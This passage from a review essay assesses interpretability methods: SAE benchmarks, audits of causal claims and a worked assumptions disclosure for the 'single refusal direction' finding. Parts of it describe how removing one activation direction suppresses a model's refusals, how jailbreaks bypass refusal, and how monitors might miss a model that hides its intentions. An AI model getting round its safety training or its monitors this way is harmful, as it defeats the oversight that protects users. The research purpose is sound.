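The noise result is less worrying for large models than it looks. The experiments used at most 20 concepts, with one feature per concept and twice as many inputs as features, so they had at most 40 inputs. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues advise against trusting the MCC when the number of features m exceeds a tenth of the number of inputs n. But they estimate the score for noise as roughly √(2 ln(m)/n), which grows very slowly with m. For 4,096 features and 400 inputs, it is about 0.2. They recommend reporting the score of random features alongside the real one, which would reveal any inflation. Choosing the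 best feature on one data set and measuring its correlation on another, as Mueller and colleagues do, largely removes the inflation.

The last row matters for the SAE results because disentanglement scores can be too high when a representation has far more entries than there are concept values, and an SAE has far more than eleven. Inflated scores may therefore explain some of the gap between good disentanglement and poor steering. They can't explain all of it, since the models' raw activations also had many more coordinates than concepts and scored lower.

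### A light tunnel with known causes

With a physical system, researchers can know the variables but cannot design the data to suit a method. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) used a tunnel with a coloured light source, two rotating polarising filters, a camera and several sensors. The variables to recover were the five control settings: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. An ordinary network trained with labels could predict all five from new images, so the images contained the necessary information.

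They tested three methods that should recover the settings without such labels. For comparison, they replaced the tunnel with a simulator that produced very similar images without noise.

| Method | Extra information it uses | Real tunnel | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Data from interventions on each setting | MCC of 0.285 | MCC of 0.891 |
| Multiview | Several groups of measurements that share some settings | Recovers the colours but not the filter angles | About the same |
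| CITRIS | Sequences in which the target of each intervention is known | R² of 0.092 with the right settings | R² of 0.120 with the right settings |

The contrastive method received 60,000 images. Its theory allows for simple additive noise, but its implementation assumes that the same settings always produce the same image. In the real tunnel, the flickering light and the camera's sensor make images vary even when the settings don't change, which probably explains the drop. The multiview method failed on the angles even though one of its inputs was a sensor that measured the angle almost perfectly. Both the multiview method and CITRIS did about as badly on the simulator, so noise was not the main reason they failed. Gamella and colleagues searched widely over settings and first checked their code on the kind of data used in the original papers, but they could not rule out problems with training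 or network design.

The experimenters chose how the control settings vary and influence one another, so the tunnel tests assumptions about how causes produce images, not about how causes are related in nature. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) fits linear probes to the representation that CLIP, a pretrained general-purpose image model, computes for tunnel images. The full tunnel measures 41 variables, and experimenters can intervene on 32 of them, so it could be used to test probes on more concepts than the generated sentences contain.

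### Sparse autoencoders on simulated activations

Researchers can test SAEs on simulated activations that exactly satisfy the central assumption that every activation is a sparse sum of feature directions. Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active at a time on average, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK, which limits active entries across a batch instead of for each input, explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none. TopK's success shows that the other SAEs did not fail for lack of information.

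In a more realistic version, some features were far more frequent than others. All four SAEs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent. They found almost only the most frequent features. This would seriously limit safety research if behaviours such as deception are rare in the training text.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features are correlated, and some can occur only with a more general one, as "golden retriever" can occur only with "dog". The SAEs have 4,096 entries, since an SAE for a real model presumably also has fewer entries than the model has features. The main score is F1, which combines the share of an entry's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences it detects. The best SAEs, of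 the Matryoshka type, reached about 0.88, while probes trained with labels averaged 0.974. (The benchmark also reports an "MCC", but this is the average cosine between learned and true directions instead of a correlation between activations.)

SAEs that use matching pursuit, which chooses active entries one at a time, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs reconstructed more of the variance but recovered the features less well. A more powerful encoder can evidently lower its error by using accidental overlaps between directions.

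Matryoshka SAEs were among the worst in one simulation and the best in the other. The simulations differ in number of dimensions, relations between features and how they score recovery. The larger one also did not include ordinary TopK SAEs. A ranking from a single simulation is therefore weak evidence about which SAE to use on a language model.

Researchers can also use simulated features to check the benchmarks they apply to real models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compares 35 SAEs trained on the features of SynthSAEBench with an "oracle" given the true directions and activations, and with three deliberately damaged SAEs. If a benchmark scores a damaged SAE close to the oracle, its scores for real models provide little evidence about recovery.

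### How far do the results carry over?

Gamella and colleagues argue that only failure on a simple test is informative, because a method that succeeds there might still fail elsewhere. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a minimum standard. But a failure carries over to a real model only if its cause is also present there. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that features overlap in their benchmark about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. The true number of features in such a model is unknown, and if it is far lower, the features its SAEs have to recover overlap less than those in the benchmark. Still, the benchmark reproduces several patterns already seen in real models, including the good recovery scores and poor reconstruction of Matryoshka SAEs and the advantage of supervised probes.

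Mueller and colleagues' experiment has the advantage of using real language models, but its sentences are simple and its four concepts vary almost independently by design. Part of its negative result should still extend to more concepts. Each additional concept adds a term to the denominator of selectivity, so testing the same features on more concepts cannot raise their selectivity. For these models and steering strengths, the scores in the table are therefore upper limits on selectivity across everything the models represent.

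Larger models may well have more selective features, so these results are not upper limits for them. The results for Pythia and Gemma show no clear trend with size. For example, TopK was more selective on the smaller model at low training correlation, but more selective on the larger model at high correlation. Since the labels come from the grammar and not from the model, researchers could run the same sentences through any larger model whose activations they can access. Extending the test to concepts such as deception would be harder, because a grammar can set a sentence's tense but not whether a model intends to mislead.

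## How should a study state its assumptions, and is the effort justified?

Researchers can seldom check a feature for a concept like deception against known values of that concept, so readers have to judge a claim about the feature by its assumptions. They can do this only if the study states them. Two position papers from 2026 propose what a study should report, and each includes a count of how often published work falls short.

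### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues recommend that every study name its estimand, the interventions it uses and the equivalence class that remains. A claim can go wrong because it needs a stronger kind of evidence than the method provides, for example if a researcher infers the effect of a change from a correlation. It can also go wrong because the evidence, though of the right kind, fits several explanations equally well.

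They use refusal as an example. If changing a model's activations makes it refuse more often, a researcher can claim that this intervention changes refusal under the tested conditions. The result does not show that the researcher has found the refusal mechanism or that the effect would hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). A researcher might also show that a particular change would have made the model refuse one successful jailbreak, but extending that result to other prompts requires a causal model of the network.

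One proposed checklist has seven entries: the estimand, the kind of evidence the method provides, the kind the claim needs, whether the evidence is strong enough, the alternative explanations it leaves open, the conditions the researcher varied to test robustness, and the models and inputs the claim covers. An alternative explanation might be that a probe relies on text length. If the evidence is too weak, the researcher can add an intervention or choose a weaker verb, such as "correlates with" instead of "implements". The conference version of the proposal adds that interventions should combine predictably for findings to generalise.

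*Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends a standard set of measurements covering attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. One of them, the necessity score, is the share of a behaviour that disappears when the researcher disables a component. Such scores help complete the checklist but can't replace it. For example, if a model answers "true" only when two components both represent a statement as true, disabling either one stops the answer. Each component has a necessity score of 1, even though neither is the only place where the model represents truth.

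### How often does the wording go beyond the evidence?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers about the internals of models. Each claim has one rating for its method and one for its wording, both from 1 (associational) to 3 (counterfactual). Linear probing counts as 1, while activation patching, ablation and steering count as 2. For wording, "predicts" counts as 1, "mediates" as 2, and "encodes", "represents" and "computes" as 3. A claim's gap is its wording rating minus its method rating, or zero if the difference is negative.

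Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 99 (53.5 per cent) can be read as stronger than their evidence. This gap was one step for 76 claims and two steps for 23. In a typical two-step gap, a paper describes a probing result as something the model "encodes". Gaps were about as common in abstracts (53.3 per cent) as elsewhere (52.9 per cent), so the lack of space in abstracts does not explain them. The average rate of gaps was 64 per cent for papers on circuit discovery and 35 per cent for papers on applied or production systems.

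A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, extracted and rated the claims using a written codebook. Humans defined the scale, reviewed worked examples and arranged a check of 43 claims against the original papers; 84 per cent of those claims needed no correction. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then rated the same claims from a fixed prompt. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's α (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.66 for the method and 0.56 for both the wording and the gap. The ratings of wording fell short of the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set in advance, and all seven models gave the same wording rating for only 34.4 per cent of the claims.

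The share of claims with a gap depends heavily on the rater. It was 34.4 per cent for DeepSeek V3 and 65.6 per cent for Mistral Large, and averaged about 51 per cent across the seven models. With the fixed prompt, Opus 4.5 found gaps in 41.9 per cent of claims, almost 12 percentage points lower than in its original annotation. "About half" fairly describes the average, but the published confidence interval of 44 to 63 per cent accounts only for the sampling of papers, not for disagreement between raters. The models may also share errors, because they were trained on much of the same text.

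The scale for wording is the weakest part of the study. The codebook classifies "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but the researchers' own checklist gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an associational one. A probing paper that followed the checklist could therefore have a two-step gap under the codebook. The checklist also classifies interchange interventions as counterfactual evidence, while the codebook's entry for distributed alignment search classifies them as interventional. Hedging did not lower a claim's rating, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". When the researchers reclassified 12 claims whose gap came only from a definite article or a conventional verb, the overall rate fell to 47.0 per cent.

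Joshi, Mueller and colleagues stress that they measured how a reader could take a sentence, and that a gap between that reading and what the methods justify doesn't make a finding unreliable. One paper in their worked examples claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm. Its methods don't justify a claim that strong, but several groups have replicated its results. One of their examples of careful wording is a 2026 paper by Kramár and colleagues on probes for monitoring a model in production. It makes claims about how well the probes perform, including where they fail to generalise, and doesn't use those results to argue about what the model represents.

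### Five requirements for causal claims

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, borrow a convention from econometrics, where a paper that estimates a causal effect normally states early on which assumptions allow the data to reveal it. They propose five requirements:

1. State in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal or an associational claim.
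2. If the claim is causal, name the identification strategy that supports it.
3. Number the identification assumptions in the main text, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

Lin and Liu distinguish identification assumptions from the validation metrics that many papers report instead. For example, the size of a patch's effect is a validation metric. It supports a claim about how the model normally works only if the patch does not act through a dormant pathway. In the toy network of Makelov and colleagues, described earlier, one patch had exactly the predicted effect even though it acted through a dormant pathway. Steering with an entry from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary can show that the entry's direction affects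 the output, but not that another dictionary would contain the same entry.

Lin and Liu audited ten papers, chosen to cover four families of methods, to find out whether they state such assumptions. One coder searched the main texts. None of the papers had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of these assumptions. None included a test that could have refuted its claim, and three had a partial sensitivity analysis. Five treated a validation metric as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three did so in part. The remaining two papers were critiques of validation methods.

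Lin and Liu hand-picked their ten papers, so the sample can't show how common the problem is. Even in a random sample of ten, finding no assumptions sections would be compatible with as many as 26 per cent of all papers having one.

Lin and Liu's second audit covered 30 papers, but it adds little on this point. Two people coded the papers from their titles, abstracts and details such as venue and year, so they couldn't see which sections the main text contains. Lin and Liu still report that none of the 30 has a dedicated assumptions section, and they call this finding robust. The audit shows at most that the abstracts don't mention such a section, which could easily be true even if several of the papers had one.

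Agreement between the coders was also low. Cohen's κ, another measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.56 for the type of claim in the abstract, 0.52 for falsifiability, 0.43 for the substitution of validation metrics and only 0.26 for the disclosure of assumptions. Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers that substituted a metric for an assumption, depending on how they resolved the disagreements. They argue that the low agreement on disclosure strengthens their case, because clear statements of assumptions would have been easy to code. But unclear categories, or abstracts with too little information, would have produced the same result.

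Some of their descriptions of other papers need correcting. They say the features studied by Bricken and colleagues (2023) came from GPT-2, but that work used a one-layer transformer. They also fault Kevin Wang and colleagues' 2023 paper on indirect object identification for not addressing a concern that they themselves say Makelov and colleagues raised a year later. A causal claim needs its assumptions no matter how many papers omit them, so the case for disclosure does not depend on these details or on the counts. But the audits are weak evidence about the field as a whole.

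### A completed disclosure for refusal

The claim that a single direction mediates refusal is a good test of these proposals, because researchers have examined it closely since it appeared. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a direction v of length 1 from the difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests. They then either steered by adding a multiple of v to an activation a, or removed the part of a that lies along v:

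a′ = a − (v·a)v.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports that removing a direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. These experiments are interventional, yet Joshi, Mueller and colleagues cite the paper as an example of describing purely associational evidence in causal language. Their codebook also rates "mediates" as interventional, so the paper's wording matches its method. Comparing these ratings does not test whether there is only one such direction, as "a single direction" can suggest. To judge that, readers need the equivalence class, which is the set of directions that would produce the same results.

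*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that, to a linear approximation, adding v has the same effect on the output as adding v + v₀ if the later layers ignore v₀. Suppose a model refuses whenever the first coordinate of its activation is above 2, and the later layers ignore the second coordinate. Adding (1, 0) or (1, 1) raises the first coordinate by the same amount, so no experiment that only adds directions can distinguish them. Removing the directions can distinguish them, at least in principle. If the activation is (3, 1), removing the direction of (1, 0) leaves (0, 1), and removing the direction of (1, 1) leaves (1, −1). The first coordinates differ, but both are below 2, so a researcher who records only whether the model refuses will see the same result for both directions in both tests.

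Real models also appear to have more than one such direction. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) used three methods to extract directions from 200 contrasts between harmful and harmless requests. The first averaged the differences. The second, singular value decomposition (SVD), found the main directions in the differences, and the third, principal component analysis (PCA), did the same after subtracting the average. All three gave directions that controlled the refusal of harmful requests on Qwen2.5-3B, as did averaging and SVD on Llama-3.1-8B. The averaging and SVD directions could be nearly the same, because SVD tends to follow the average difference when it is large, so PCA's success on Qwen is better evidence for a distinct direction. *Minionese*, a 2026 paper on multilingual safety, also reports that Wollschläger and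 colleagues (2025) found cones of directions, each containing infinitely many that can control refusal.

It is also unclear whether the direction should be called "harmfulness" or "refusal". Chat models mostly refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so the two nearly always agree in the contrast, like truth and common belief in the earlier examples. According to *Minionese*, Zhao and colleagues separated them in 2025 by finding a direction for harmfulness at the instruction and another for refusal just after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal even though the activations still represented the request as harmful.

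There are also several types of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 categories and finds that each has its own direction. The directions for safety refusals are closer to one another than to those for refusals based on a model's limited abilities. Steering along any of them led to a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) separates two components in Gemma-2-9B, one for refusals of harmful requests and one for "self-reference" refusals. Removing either component selectively reduced refusals of that type.

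Wang and colleagues also instructed models to refuse everything, including a request to compare nuclear fission with fusion. Removing the directions derived from the harmful–harmless contrast did little to stop these refusals. They then built subspaces of up to five dimensions from pairs of refusing and complying answers, but removing these had little effect on Llama and made many of Qwen's answers incoherent. A better search might still find a subspace of five or fewer dimensions that works, so these results do not prove that refusal in general needs more. Each test setting also had only 50 requests.

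With these findings, a disclosure for the original claim could look like this.

| Entry | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Type of claim | Causal, about averages over prompts |
| Estimand | The change in the refusal rate on harmful requests after removing v, and on harmless requests after adding it |
| Interventions | Removal and addition of v in 13 open chat models |
| Equivalence class | All directions that have the same effects on refusal in these tests, of which there are several and perhaps infinitely many |
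| Scope | Refusals that result from safety training, not every refusal that a user or developer can request |

The identification assumptions need more detail, because each supports a different part of the claim.

| Assumption | What would count against it | What remains of the claim if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast between prompts isolates refusal | Harmfulness and refusal vary separately, as Zhao and colleagues found | The direction controls refusal but may carry harmfulness, or both |
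| The intervention uses a pathway that the model normally uses | The direction has an effect where copying the whole activation has none | Researchers can control refusal this way but have not explained how the model refuses |
| The measure counts only genuine changes in refusal | Incoherent answers count as successes | The true effect is smaller than the reported one |

A claim that fits this disclosure is that, in these 13 models, removing one direction suppresses refusals of harmful requests and adding it causes refusals of harmless ones, but other directions may do the same. This keeps the practical result but no longer implies that the direction is unique or that its name is certainly correct.

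### Is success on a well-chosen task enough?

Some researchers doubt that interpretability needs this much care about uniqueness. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues discuss a 2025 proposal by Nanda and colleagues to choose proxy tasks on which success would bring researchers closer to an ultimate goal, and to judge progress by behaviour on those tasks rather than by internal metrics. Considerable evidence supports this view. Locatello and colleagues could not use reconstruction error to select disentangled models, and Heap and colleagues found that descriptions of features scored well even for random networks. Testing a method on a task with a measurable outcome can reveal that it only looks good on such metrics.

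Joshi, Mueller and colleagues reply that success on a proxy supports a conclusion about the goal only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail at the goal. Suppose a company wants to detect harmful requests, and one monitor measures the model's harmfulness signal while another measures its tendency to refuse. Both might be perfect on ordinary requests, so a proxy task without jailbreaks cannot show which one to choose. If a jailbreak suppresses refusal but leaves the harmfulness signal intact, only the harmfulness monitor will detect the harmful request.

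A pragmatist can accept this argument and add jailbreaks to the proxy task. The company wants to estimate each monitor's accuracy on the requests it cares about. That accuracy is identifiable if every explanation that fits the evidence predicts the same value, so the company still doesn't need a unique explanation of either monitor.

The disagreement matters most when nobody can measure success at the goal itself. A company that labels a random sample of real requests every week can estimate its monitor's accuracy without a theory of what the monitor measures. But if the company is worried that a model hides its intentions, reliable labels may not exist. It then has to explain why success on the proxy should carry over to the goal, and that explanation will contain identifying assumptions whether or not anyone states them.

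### Must an explanation be unique?

Méloux, Portet and colleagues, who found thousands of explanations for tiny networks, consider it reasonable to accept an explanation that isn't unique if it predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it. They point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but give identical predictions. They also question whether uniqueness is achievable, because some questions about circuits are computationally intractable and identifiability may require unrealistic constraints.

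The comparison with mechanics is convincing only for explanations that agree on everything anyone could test. A physicist can choose between the two formulations of mechanics for convenience because their predictions are the same. But the NAND and NOR labels for a neuron in one of the paper's own networks led to different predictions, so anyone who wants to edit that network needs to know which label predicts the result correctly.

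Méloux, Portet and colleagues doubt that researchers who want a unique explanation can get one just by preferring simpler explanations. In their experiments, choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation, and they see little reason to dismiss a very different explanation because it has one extra node. They find a stricter form of causal abstraction more promising, which would require an explanation to account for all the network's states and to justify leaving out any component.

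Joshi, Mueller and colleagues also allow for multiple explanations, starting from the theory of identifiability. They don't assume that a single true list of concepts lies behind the activations, and what a study can identify depends on how the researcher interacts with the model. In the refusal example, the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) are equivalent for a researcher who can only add directions, but not for one who can also remove them and measure the first coordinate. A claim that a concept is identifiable is therefore incomplete unless the researcher states which interactions they used.

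How much ambiguity is acceptable also depends on the task. Any effective direction may do for switching off refusals, but changing when a model refuses without affecting how it recognises harm requires separating the concepts of refusal and harm.

The drawback of this flexible standard is that deployment can introduce interactions the study did not include. Users write new jailbreaks and developers retrain the model, and two directions that were equivalent in the study may then behave differently. Researchers who define identifiability relative to their own tests therefore also have to say which later uses those tests represent.

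### Symmetry as an alternative starting point

Barbiero and colleagues propose, in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026), to define interpretability by the transformations that should leave an explanation unchanged. As Joshi, Mueller and colleagues summarise the idea, two internal descriptions may be transformations of each other and produce the same behaviour. Any difference between their explanations then comes from the interpreter's choice of description and not from the model. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), which also builds on symmetries, calls a function f invariant under a group of transformations if

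f(g·z) = f(z)

for every transformation g in the group and every z. For example, |z| is invariant under the change from z to −z.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues see this approach as complementary to identifiability, but they find it unclear how violating a symmetry would cause a concrete failure in an existing method. They also worry that people will choose symmetries that suit human interpreters and overlook structure that affects the model's behaviour.

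An earlier example partly answers their first objection. Rescaling a network's last hidden layer by diag(2, 0.5) changed the angles between activations but none of the predictions. A researcher who reported such an angle as a fact about what the network had learned to predict would have been wrong, because the predictions don't determine the angle.

The second objection is harder to answer, because someone has to decide which differences an explanation may ignore. Evidence can settle part of this, since an explanation should at least ignore differences that no available test can detect. Beyond that, the choice of symmetry reflects a preference about what people need to know. For example, an interpreter could ignore the difference between harmfulness and refusal because both lead to the same answer on ordinary prompts. The explanation would be simpler but would miss what happens during a jailbreak.

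### Could disclosure become an empty routine?

Lin and Liu acknowledge that their assumptions section could become boilerplate. An author could copy a standard list, call every item plausible and run the same experiments as before. Lin and Liu recommend that reviewers look for substantive assumptions and for findings that would refute them, and they provide templates for four families of methods. The templates make assumptions easier to disclose, but they also make it easier to copy a list without thinking. Lin and Liu note that econometrics still has disputes about identification, and they give no measurements of how much the convention of stating assumptions has reduced mistaken claims there.

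The most useful safeguard is probably requiring a study to name a finding that would count against each assumption. If the refusal paper had stated in 2024 that a separate direction for harmfulness would cast doubt on its interpretation, readers would have known which part of the claim to revise and which to keep when Zhao and colleagues reported one in 2025. Stating only "we assume that this direction represents refusal" would not have helped them decide.

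Lin and Liu also respond to the views that interpretability is a form of engineering and that formal disclosure is premature. They would exempt papers that make no causal claims, and they ask other authors only to state the assumptions their methods already need. Even some causal claims need few assumptions. A researcher who sets the activations directly can measure the average effect on the tested prompts much as in any controlled experiment. The difficult assumptions are needed to say which concept or mechanism produced the effect, so a paper that reports only the effect could have a very short assumptions section.

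Stating the assumptions takes little work for most studies. The refusal disclosure fits into two small tables, although filling them in required two years of later work by other groups. In 2024, several entries would have been open questions, which is still useful for a reader to know. Testing the assumptions takes more work, since it may require new prompts, retrained models or randomised networks. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues say that their checklist should not discourage exploratory research, and for such work it may be enough to name the estimand and the most obvious rival concept. The more demanding tests are easier to justify when a developer plans to rely on a feature in situations where nobody can check whether it is right.
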